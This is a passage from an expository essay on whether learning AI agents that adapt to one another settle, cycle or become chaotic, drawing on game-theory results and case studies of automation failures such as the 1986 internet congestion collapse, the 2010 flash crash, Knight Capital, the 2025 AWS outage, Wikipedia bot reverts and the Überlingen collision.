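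The reply also doesn't cover the tendency of copies to act alike, which requires no adaptation. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name would probably have done so even if they had never exchanged a message. On this point, the frozen-agent view is closer to the fixed-rule view.

Engineers can read and delete what an agent has learned more easily when it is stored in notes than when it is spread across billions of weights. But freezing the weights doesn't affect the notes, and clearing an agent's own notes may not remove the information everywhere. When a researcher pressed Ash to forget some names, it removed them from its saved files, but they were still in its current conversation. In the July incident, agents' virtual machines sometimes reset, which returned their memory to an earlier state, but their messages stayed on the board, where any agent could read them again.

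## When joint learning settles, cycles or becomes chaotic

Nearly all the Mythos 5 episodes with three warring agents ended in a truce, so mutual adaptation can settle, although the two learners in matching pennies never did. Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied when learning settles and when it doesn't, mostly in games where the same players meet repeatedly and adjust how often they choose each move. If the players in such a game had fixed policies, each would face a completely stationary environment. Any cycles or chaos in their policies must therefore come from learning, which makes these results a useful test of premise 3.

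### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

A single point can represent all the players' policies, with one coordinate for each probability. The point moves as the players learn. It may come to rest at a fixed point, where further updates change nothing. It may instead approach a limit cycle, a closed loop that it then repeats forever, so observing one full lap is enough to predict the next.

Chaos is motion that stays within bounds, never repeats, and magnifies small differences. The Lyapunov exponent measures the magnification. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, and the distance grows on average as

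$$d_t \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

then $\lambda$ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. When it is negative, small differences die out. When it is positive, they grow until they are as large as the bounds allow. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 per update and an observer knows the policies to within one part in a million. The observer's forecast stays within 10% for about 115 updates. Measuring the policies a thousand times more precisely adds only 69.

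Learning can cause chaos, but so can a fixed rule. For example, repeatedly replacing a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$ doubles small errors at each step on average, so an error of one part in a billion ruins the forecast after about 30 steps.

The number of dimensions also matters. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a point moving smoothly in a plane can do little in the long run except settle or cycle, because its path can't cross itself. This guarantee fails in three or more dimensions, where paths have room to pass around one another, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*. It also fails when policies jump from one value to the next. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, found chaos with only two players and two moves each.

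### Why zero-sum learners keep circling

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Milionis and colleagues list a 2018 theorem by Mertikopoulos and colleagues about a broad family of continuous learning rules in these games. If the equilibrium gives every move some probability, the policies don't settle. From almost every starting point, they return arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely often, which is called recurrence.

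Matching pennies shows why. If the learning steps are infinitely small, the matcher's bias $x$ changes at a rate proportional to $y$, and the mismatcher's bias $y$ at the same multiple of $-x$. With that multiple set to 1,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(x^2 + y^2\right) = 2xy - 2yx = 0.$$

The distance from equilibrium never changes, so the pair circles it forever. The earlier example drifted outward by 2% per step because it used finite steps, each of which leaves the circle in a straight line.

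Larger zero-sum games have a similar conserved quantity. Under replicator dynamics, a standard learning rule, the probability of a move grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's current average. Each player's distance from its equilibrium policy is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This distance shrinks at a rate equal to how much more the equilibrium policy would currently score than the player's own. But if one player scores two points below its equilibrium payoff, the other must score two points above. The first player therefore approaches equilibrium at the same rate as the second moves away, and the total distance stays constant.

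That keeps the policies within bounds. In suitable coordinates, the motion also preserves the volume of any small cloud of starting points. Because the space is limited, the cloud must eventually overlap the place where it started, which is why the policies return.

Endless circling can still produce orderly averages. In the version with finite steps, the matcher's bias changes by $0.2\,y_t$ each time. As long as neither bias has hit its limit, the mismatcher's average bias over $T$ steps is therefore

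$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t = \frac{x_T - x_0}{0.2\,T}.$$

During the first cycle of 32 steps, the mismatcher's bias swings between about $-0.12$ and $0.16$ but averages only 0.014. In the continuous version, $x$ stays on its circle, so the average tends to zero. Under many learning rules in zero-sum games, time-averaged policies likewise approach equilibrium even if the policies themselves do not.

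How much this helps depends on what can go wrong. An advertiser whose bidding program overpays on Monday and underpays on Tuesday may care only about the month's total, but a power line can fail at peak load even when the average load is reasonable.

### Random games with fifty moves

Matching pennies could be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random to find out how typical such behaviour is. Each of two players, Alice and Bob, had 50 moves. Their payoffs for every combination of moves were drawn from a normal distribution and then kept fixed. Each player's 50 probabilities add up to 1, so 49 numbers describe one player's policy and 98 describe both.

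Each player keeps a score for every move, called its attraction. If $\Pi_{ij}$ is Alice's payoff when she plays move $i$ and Bob plays move $j$, and $y_j$ is the probability that Bob plays $j$, her attractions and her own probabilities $x_i$ are

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \sum_j \Pi_{ij}\, y_j(t), \qquad x_i(t) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k(t)}}.$$

Bob does the same with his own payoffs. The memory-loss parameter $\alpha$ is 0 if a player gives all past rounds equal weight and 1 if only the latest counts. The intensity of choice $\beta$ controls how strongly attractions affect behaviour. At $\beta = 0$ a player is equally likely to choose any move, while at a high $\beta$ the player mostly chooses the move with the highest attraction, even if its lead is small.

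The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ works like friction. If one move earns a point more per round than another, its lead in attraction levels off at $1/\alpha$, so the odds in its favour level off at $e^{\beta/\alpha}$ to 1. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. With a memory ten times longer ($\alpha = 0.001$), they are about 22,000 to 1. Players with short memories never lean far towards any move, so they give each other little reason to change, whereas a player with a long memory commits heavily and gives the opponent a strong reason to respond.

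Galla and Farmer also varied how the players' payoffs were related, using a parameter $\Gamma$. At $\Gamma = -1$ the game is zero-sum, and at $\Gamma = 0$ the two players' payoffs are uncorrelated. When $\Gamma$ was near $-1$ and memory was short, learning generally settled. With uncorrelated payoffs and long memory, it usually cycled or became chaotic. The chaos had the most dimensions when payoffs were moderately opposed, at about $\Gamma = -0.6$, and Galla and Farmer say they don't understand why. In one such game, a move could be very likely for a while and then have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$.

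The players' total payoff fluctuated in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as prices do in financial markets. Some runs behaved irregularly for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a joint test that ended too early would have led to the wrong conclusion about them.

The number of dimensions of the chaos affects whether anyone can forecast it. If the policies trace out a low-dimensional shape, an observer can look for past moments that resemble the present and see what happened next. If the shape is high-dimensional, no practical amount of data contains a close enough match. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn with any algorithm.

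### The effect of more players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to $p$ players. When payoffs are uncorrelated and the number of moves is very large, the boundary between settling and not settling lies at

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} = \sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. Learning settles if the ratio is above this value. The threshold is about 1.65 for two players and 4.95 for ten. At a ratio of 10, learning settles with 37 players but not with 38. Whatever the ratio, enough players will eventually make learning unstable, and the same holds when their payoffs are opposed. In this sense, the stable region shrinks to nothing.

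The formula reflects feedback among the players. If one player's policy changes slightly, the payoffs of the other $p-1$ change too, and their reactions then affect the first player. Independent disturbances partly cancel, so their combined size and the friction needed to absorb them both grow with the square root of the number of disturbances.

Two players in a zero-sum game are an exception, since any memory loss makes them spiral inward and settle. Without memory loss, the rule becomes replicator dynamics in the limit of small steps, and the players circle as before. With three or more players, even zero-sum games can be chaotic over a range of ratios.

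Computer memory limited how far Sanders and colleagues could check the formula. A game with ten players and ten moves each would require a hundred billion random payoffs. They simulated at most five players, with four moves each, and the predicted boundary was noticeably inaccurate at that size. It was more accurate for two players with 50 moves each.

They also found that chaos is not the usual result when payoffs are positively correlated, as in a team with shared goals. With long memories, such players generally settle on one of many fixed points, depending on where they start. Similarly, in the doorway example, the first few encounters determine which robot ends up waiting.

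A large number of agents doesn't produce chaos if few of them affect one another. In *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, Czechowski and Piliouras (2022) studied connected networks in which each player has two moves and a payoff that depends on at most one other player. They proved that, under a wide class of continuous learning rules, these networks can settle or cycle but never become chaotic, regardless of the payoffs or the number of players, because influence can travel around at most one loop. In the random games, by contrast, every player affects every other.

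### Learners who don't know what the others want

So far, the outcome has depended on particular learning rules. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no uncoupled learning rule always reaches equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current policy and on its own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. The proof doesn't assume that players are rational or even that they try to improve their scores.

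One of their proofs uses three players with two options each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose at random with equal odds.

Now suppose player 1 picks its first option 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%. A slight change to player 3's payoffs would make this the equilibrium, because player 1's equilibrium odds are those that leave player 3 indifferent between its options. In that altered game, a rule that always finds equilibrium would have to keep player 1 at 51%. But player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so it can't tell the two games apart and must stay at 51% in the original game too.

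The same argument applies to the other two players, so no player's deviation corrects itself. Near the equilibrium, the rates at which deviations grow or shrink in different directions must therefore add up to zero. If deviations shrink in some directions, they grow in others, so the players can't converge to the equilibrium from every nearby position.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on the current state. It doesn't apply if players know they are in a special kind of game, such as a zero-sum game, where a player can work out its opponent's payoffs from its own. Hart and Mas-Colell also mention a randomised rule that stays close to equilibrium most of the time but keeps leaving and returning.

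Rival firms' bidding programs are a natural example of uncoupled learners, since each sees its own profits but not the others'. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment weren't uncoupled, because they knew one another's costs and could work out what the others earned at any price. Agents that run on the same model and have similar instructions may often be able to guess one another's goals, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them.

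### A game with a ring of equilibria

Some games have no deterministic rule that converges to equilibrium from every starting point, even if players know everyone's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved this in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*. They dropped the uncoupledness condition and required only that players stay put once they are in equilibrium.

The example is a two-player game in which each player has three moves and the equilibria form a closed ring. The space of all possible policies has no hole, but a convergent rule would have to carry that whole space smoothly into a thin band around the ring, and that band does have a hole. The proof uses topology to show that this is impossible, for the same reason that a rubber sheet can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing.

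The result depends on a strict definition of convergence. Some quantity must fall along every path until the players reach equilibrium, and it must have the same value all the way around the ring. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule on a flat disc that moves every interior point straight up until it stops at the rim. The rule fails their test even though every path reaches the rim. A point just inside the bottom of the rim travels to the top, so the quantity would have to be lower at the top than at the bottom. Tiny nudges could then move the point back down along the rim, and the trip could begin again. The theorem therefore rules out a kind of convergence that survives small errors, but not every way of reaching equilibrium.

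Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, had already proposed describing a game's long-run behaviour by the states it can return to with arbitrarily small nudges, rather than by its equilibria.

A game with a whole ring of equilibria is also very unusual, and almost any change to its payoffs breaks the ring. For ordinary games, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works, in which players calculate one equilibrium in advance and head straight for it. But nobody knows a fast way to calculate an equilibrium in large games, and players who follow this rule are hardly learning from experience. Convergence also fails for approximate equilibria, where each player may fall slightly short of its best response, in a family of games and not just isolated examples. This result assumes that players stop moving at every approximate equilibrium. None of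 these results covers players who choose their next policy at random, who can eventually get close to equilibrium by blind search.

### Games in which learners settle

An impossibility theorem needs only one counterexample, and many games have a structure that makes learners settle. The simplest case is a potential game, which has a single function $\Phi$ of all players' actions. When any one player changes its action, its payoff changes by the same amount as $\Phi$, so a player that raises its own payoff also raises $\Phi$. Pangallo and colleagues credit Monderer and Shapley (1996) with proving that learning converges in such games.

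The doorway is a potential game under reasonable payoffs. Suppose a robot scores 1 for going through alone and 0 for waiting, and each robot scores $-1$ if both go. Let $\Phi$ be 1 when exactly one robot goes and 0 otherwise. If both are waiting and one switches to "go", its score and $\Phi$ both rise by 1. The same happens if both are going and one switches to "wait". Once exactly one robot goes, neither can improve by switching, so learning stops there. The robots have to improve one at a time or in small steps, because if both switch at once, they can keep alternating between both going and both waiting. Two internet networks with matching preferences can cycle in the same way.

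Pangallo and colleagues worked out what happens in every type of game with two players and two moves. For each of the opponent's moves, a player prefers one of its own two moves. Across the two players, this gives four preferences and 16 possible combinations of them.

| Type of game | Example | Combinations | What fast learners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-solvable | Prisoner's dilemma | 12 | Settle on the only equilibrium |
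| Coordination or anticoordination | Two robots at a doorway | 2 | Settle on one of two equilibria |
| Discoordination | Matching pennies | 2 | Often cycle or become chaotic |

In a discoordination game, each player's best reply gives the other a reason to switch, and this can continue forever. If payoffs were independent random numbers, only one game in eight would be of this type. Large random games can form such loops in many more ways, which helps explain why Galla and Farmer found so much instability.

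Players who react weakly to payoffs can settle in all three types, but they may settle near 50/50, far from any equilibrium. So convergence doesn't show that they have learned to play well.

### Better rules and broader targets

A different learning rule can also stop the circling. Milionis and colleagues list several methods whose current policies, and not only their averages, converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence. One such method is optimistic mirror descent, in which a player treats the most recent change in its incentives as a forecast of the next one. In matching pennies, the updates become

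$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.2\,(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

With the same game and learning rate, the distance from equilibrium now shrinks by about 2.1% per step after the first few steps, instead of growing by 2%. But both players must use the new rule. If only the matcher uses it, the distance still grows by slightly less than 0.1% per step, so one company can't guarantee convergence by improving its own program.

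The most general positive result assumes much less about the learners, but its conclusion is also weaker. If every player's average regret, measured against its best fixed action, tends to zero, the frequencies of the players' joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The result follows almost directly from the definition of regret and holds for any number of players and any payoffs.

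The weakness is that this set can be very large. With the same doorway payoffs, it includes at least three quite different patterns:

- The robots take turns and never collide.
- Each robot tosses a coin, and they collide in a quarter of their encounters.
- Each robot goes through alone in a third of their encounters, and they collide in the remaining third.

In the last pattern, each robot averages 0. Always waiting would also earn 0, and always going would earn $-1/3$ because the other robot goes two-thirds of the time. Neither robot has any regret, despite the collisions. Engineers therefore can't use a guarantee of low regret to predict how often the robots will crash.

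Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled learners can reach correlated equilibria, even though they can't always reach a Nash equilibrium. They half-jokingly suggest a conservation law under which some coordination has to come from either the learning rule or the definition of equilibrium.

### How much carries over to deployed agents

The games in these theorems are much simpler than the situations deployed agents face. The payoffs are the same in every round, and nothing carries over except what the players have learned. A delivery robot, by contrast, changes its surroundings as it moves, and its battery runs down. Leaving out such changes probably makes the theory too optimistic in some ways, because a changing environment can add further feedback loops.

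The learners are idealised too. In Galla and Farmer's model, each player knows what each of its 50 moves would have earned on average, as if it had played infinitely many rounds between updates. A real bidding program gets the result of one bid at a time. Sanders and colleagues expect noise to make complex behaviour more common, and report that the deterministic and noisy versions of the two-player model didn't differ dramatically.

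The use of random payoffs is harder to defend. Galla and Farmer argue that their map of stable and unstable regions can predict how learning will go in any complicated two-player game, because any set of payoffs is a possible draw from their distribution. But the payoffs in a real game may be very unusual for that distribution. Companies design auctions, traffic rules and marketplaces so that their users have compatible incentives, and many interactions involve only a few neighbours. Random games are a reasonable default when nothing is known about the incentives, but they are poor evidence about a particular system whose payoffs someone could measure.

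It's also unclear how the model applies to agents with frozen weights. A language model that rereads its notes adapts, but not by a smooth formula with a known $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An agent that discards old messages might behave like a player with a short memory, which would make a group of such agents more stable, but nobody has shown that the analogy holds. Galla and Farmer compared their model with published experiments on people, which suggested a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of about 0.03. That could put human players in the chaotic region, but the experiments used games with only a few moves.

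Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no chaos in frontier AI systems, but they were noting a lack of observations, not a negative test result. Anthropic's 2026 experiments don't settle whether such chaos occurs, since two groups of agents can take completely different paths to the same truce.

A direct test would be fairly simple with frozen weights. Researchers could save the state of a group of agents and run it twice with the same random draws, changing one unimportant word in one message in the second run. They would measure how quickly the runs diverged and repeat the test with many different words. A rerun with no changed word would show how much of the divergence came from the hardware. If the runs diverged quickly, nobody could forecast the agents' exact behaviour for long, although this wouldn't show whether that behaviour was harmful.

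### Unpredictable paths and harmful outcomes

Harm depends on how agents affect people and property, and those effects can be steady even when the agents' policies are not. Engineers can design a roof for the heaviest snow they expect, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year. Similarly, two chaotic learners could go through a shared doorway in an unpredictable order and still never collide.

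Learners that never settle can do better than they would in equilibrium. For some ring-shaped networks of players, Czechowski and Piliouras give conditions under which the time-averaged total payoff is at least as high as in a Nash equilibrium, whether or not learning converges. They also cite a three-player game in which the players earn more in total by cycling than they would in equilibrium. But this isn't a general rule, and other work they cite links chaos to very inefficient outcomes.

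Stable learning can be harmful too. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Learners who respond to their payoffs will reliably settle on mutual betrayal, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. When sellers learn to keep prices high, that outcome is also stable, and customers pay more for as long as it lasts.

Chaos is most worrying when rare extremes cause the damage. Galla and Farmer's games have bursts, so swings much larger than anything in the test could follow a week of quiet results. More testing would help if the bursts kept roughly the same size and frequency, even though their timing remained unpredictable. Galla and Farmer's players have the same 50 moves throughout, but testing would help much less if agents were also gaining new moves, as the seekers did when they learned to ride boxes.

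## What failures of ordinary automation show

Accident reports are evidence of what deployed machines have done, whereas theorems and random games show what learning agents could do. Until recently, few deployed machines learned anything. The fixed-rule view depends on cases in which machines that did not learn caused severe surprises. Such cases are compatible with the co-adaptation view if engineers could reproduce the failures and fix them permanently, since continued learning might make both harder.

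### The internet collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the problem to a timer.

A computer that sends a packet of data waits for an acknowledgement. If none arrives in time, it treats the packet as lost and sends it again. The recommended waiting time was twice the average round trip. But round-trip times vary more as a network gets busier, and Jacobson calculated that this rule would work only at loads of up to 30%. Above that, computers sent second copies of packets that were only late. These copies made the queues longer, which delayed more packets and caused more duplicates.

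Jacobson modelled the load $L_i$ in each short interval as

$$L_i = N + \gamma L_{i-1},$$

where $N$ represents new traffic and $\gamma$ is the fraction of the previous load that carries over, including the duplicates it causes. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the load settles at $2N$. If $\gamma$ is above 1, it grows exponentially, as the booksellers' prices did when the product of their ratios was above 1.

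A test of a single sender would have exposed part of the problem. Jacobson recorded one connection between two workstations across a slow link. The old software used only 35% of the available bandwidth and sent some data five times. He repeated the test at the same time of day, with the same machines and path, using software that started with one packet and increased its rate as acknowledgements arrived. It resent nothing, and the effective rate rose from 7 to 16 kilobytes per second. This test couldn't show how thousands of senders delay one another, but it reproduced a failure and showed that the new software fixed it.

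The repair made the software more adaptive. The old timer used a fixed multiple of the average round-trip time, while the new one also measured how much round-trip times varied. Senders now halved their rate after a loss. Designers still wrote every response, but the old rule had failed partly because it responded to too few changes in network conditions.

The internet has since grown enormously without another general collapse like that one, but engineers have kept revising the rules. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes TCP Vegas, a 1994 design that treats increasing delay as an early sign of congestion, and two later designs that built on this idea.

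### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Many of the nearly 8,000 securities traded that day had similar swings, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), carried out the investigation.

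At 2:32 p.m., a firm that Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, valued the contracts at over $4 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

That rule is reasonable if high volume means there are many willing buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, according to the regulators' final report, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. All of this trading counted as volume, so the selling program sped up and finished in about 20 minutes.

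A simple model shows how the feedback works. Suppose other investors trade $B$ contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to $m$ trades in all, including resales. Then volume follows

$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,m\,V_t.$$

With $m = 5$, volume settles at about $1.8B$. With $m = 12$, it eventually grows by about 8% a minute until the program runs out of contracts to sell. The real market was far more complicated, but the model shows why testing the selling program against a fixed record of trading volume would have missed the danger.

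At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Chilton notes that by then, traders who profit from price differences between markets had spread the disruption to other venues.

Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, conclude that high-frequency traders added to the crash but didn't cause it. They found that these traders didn't change how they traded as prices fell. Their usual behaviour therefore probably became damaging because it met an unusually large sale, not because they learned a new strategy that afternoon. Trading firms keep their code secret, so we can't rule out that some programs in the market were learning.

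Regulators responded with another fixed rule, which automatically paused trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far too fast. This rule also interacted with the rest of the market. On 24 August 2015, it triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, which made it harder for traders to price funds that held the paused shares.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years:

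1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code in the system that sent orders to the market.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares. Nobody retested Power Peg.
3. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the system's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
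4. On 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending more orders because it no longer had a working counter.

In trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system made 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order, for more than 397 million shares. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

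Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's failure was severe and involved no learning, but it is weak evidence about interaction. No other firm's software needed to malfunction, and retesting Power Peg alone in 2005 could have revealed the fault. An internal system also warned Knight's staff on the day, sending 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" from 8:01 a.m., but nobody had acted on them when the market opened at 9:30.

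### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service run by the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). It relies on the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into the numerical addresses computers use to reach each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two kinds of program that kept those addresses up to date. A Planner regularly produced a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three independent Enactors carried out the plans, so that the service could survive losing one or two of them.

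Late on 19 October, the following happened in the company's Northern Virginia region:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and started to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these and began to delete old ones.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
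4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, leaving DynamoDB's main regional address with no machines behind it.

The missing plan also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Each program had followed a sensible rule, and the failure came from the order of events.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but other automated systems had fallen behind. One of them managed AWS's physical servers and had to renew a short-lived "lease" on each. When DynamoDB came back, this system tried to renew a huge number of leases, but they expired before it could finish, so it queued the same work again. AWS calls this a "congestive collapse", and it closely resembles what happened in 1986. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually reduced the incoming work and restarted some machines.

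A third problem arose in the systems that spread traffic across servers. New servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, so they alternately failed and passed automatic health checks. In response, other automation removed healthy capacity until engineers switched off part of that automation. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m. on 20 October, more than 14 hours after it began.

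An ordinary test of all the Enactors together would probably have missed the failure, because it required an unusually long delay at the wrong time. Engineers could have looked for it by delaying one Enactor at different points. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, includes formal modelling among the lessons of the outage. In formal modelling, engineers describe a system mathematically so that a computer can check possible sequences of events, including very unlikely ones.

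AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the fault before using them again. It also promised to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove at once and to add tests of recovery from lost leases. But AWS lists five major incidents in Northern Virginia between November 2020 and October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier incident in which storage servers overloaded another part of DynamoDB with repeated requests, and fixing one retry problem doesn't prevent a similar one elsewhere.

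### Were Wikipedia's bots fighting?

Wikipedia's bots are programs that edit its pages automatically. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied how often these bots reverted, or undid, one another's edits in 13 languages from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times, while humans reverted one another an average of 3 times. Some pairs of bots went on reverting each other for years.

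Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that the higher number doesn't mean bots fight more than people do, because bots also make far more edits. They still concluded that Wikipedia's bots interact "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans". In the Oxford Internet Institute interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, co-author Taha Yasseri said the result was surprising because the bots weren't competing and all had the same goal.

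Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most of these reverts were routine maintenance. One of their examples concerns redirects, which take readers from an alternative title to the main article. In 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in "Japan–United States relations", and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This counts as one bot reverting another, but both bots were running the same code, and each was following a human editor's change.

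Geiger and Halfaker examined 561,936 reverts between bots in seven languages. In 93.9% of cases, the other bot didn't revert back. They then sorted the reverts by the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits, and found that only about 0.5% might have been part of a real conflict.

Geiger and Halfaker's reply is convincing because they examined what the edits did, but their exact figure is less certain. They treated long gaps between reverts as a sign of routine work, so they could have counted a very slow conflict as routine. A faulty bot can also describe its edits wrongly, although the researchers checked samples of the edits themselves. Both had long edited Wikipedia and had worked for the foundation that runs it, which helped them interpret the records but may also have made them sympathetic to how Wikipedia manages its bots.

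Even if the figure is right, 0.5% is about 3,000 reverts, and some of the conflicts were real. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form. FrescoBot shortened the links every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. This lasted from April 2010 to October 2012, even though the bots' developers didn't really disagree. One of them fixed the problem once somebody pointed it out.

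Another conflict came from a bug. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references but instead deleted part of each one, and it labeled the edits as source rescues. AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage and CyberBot II kept repeating it, for a total of 396 reverts across 15 pages.

Most of the reverts that Tsvetkova and colleagues counted came from bots that maintained links between Wikipedia's language editions. The researchers believe this activity stopped in 2013, when Wikipedia moved those links to a central database. A raw count of reverts can mislead because it includes clean-up work. Over 20 days, a bot called Addbot removed the old links with Wikipedia's approval, reverting 146,614 edits by other bots.

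### Collision avoidance and Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) shows what designers can achieve when they plan for interaction from the start. Each aircraft's unit contacts nearby aircraft by radio and estimates when they will be closest. If a collision seems possible, the unit tells the pilot to climb or descend.

Two aircraft that both climb could still collide, just as two robots that both wait still block a doorway. To prevent this, the first unit to select a direction sends its choice to the other, which selects the opposite. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice, whereas the two-second robots had no rule for breaking ties.

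Engineers tested this fixed logic on very large numbers of simulated encounters between equipped aircraft, using radar records of real traffic to make them realistic. They also had to model the pilots, and the standard assumption was that a pilot would begin to follow an instruction within five seconds.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both planes, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

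TCAS had correctly chosen opposite directions. This version could reverse its instructions if an aircraft went the wrong way, but it often failed to do so when both aircraft were moving in the same direction at nearly the same height. Version 7.1 later corrected this. After German investigators found the existing rules incomplete and partly contradictory, aviation authorities made it clearer that pilots must follow TCAS if a controller contradicts it.

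In January 2001, two airliners narrowly avoided a collision over Japan after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite an instruction to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. It took until December 2015, almost 15 years later, for European regulators to require the repair, version 7.1, on all aircraft that had to carry TCAS.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists the two real Wikipedia conflicts separately because one came from incompatible rules and the other from a bug. Component tests again include tests against fixed partners.

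| Case | Did it need interaction? | Did any component learn? | Would a component test have caught it? | Would a joint test have caught it? | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet collapse, 1986 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, under heavy load | Yes, with later revisions |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Yes | Not the selling program; others unknown | No | Possibly, with realistic traders | Partly |
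| Knight Capital, 2012 | Only within Knight's own system | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| AWS outage, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Only with the right delay | Unknown |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it ran for two months | Apparently |
| CyberBot II and AnomieBOT | Only for the repeated reverts | No | Yes | Yes | Apparently |
| TCAS at Überlingen, 2002 | Yes | No | No | Yes, if a pilot disobeyed | Apparently |

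Severe surprises didn't require learning. The cases without any known learning include a collision that killed 71 people and an outage that affected a large part of AWS's business. In four of the seven rows, a component test would have missed the problem. Premise 4 predicts this pattern for learning agents, but it occurred among fixed rules.

The column for joint tests overstates how many failures testers would have caught. Most of its positive answers depend on a condition, such as a two-month test or a pilot who disobeys, that is obvious only after the accident. To find the October 2025 failure in advance, AWS's engineers would have had to consider every program that might be delayed and every point at which the delay might happen. Fixed rules made it possible to reconstruct the failure, but they didn't show where to look beforehand.

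### Reproducing a failure

Reconstruction is still valuable because engineers who know the rules, the starting conditions and the order of events can replay a failure and check whether a proposed repair prevents it. Jacobson did this with two workstations. Aircraft engineers can run the Überlingen flight paths through old and new versions of the TCAS logic and compare the resulting instructions.

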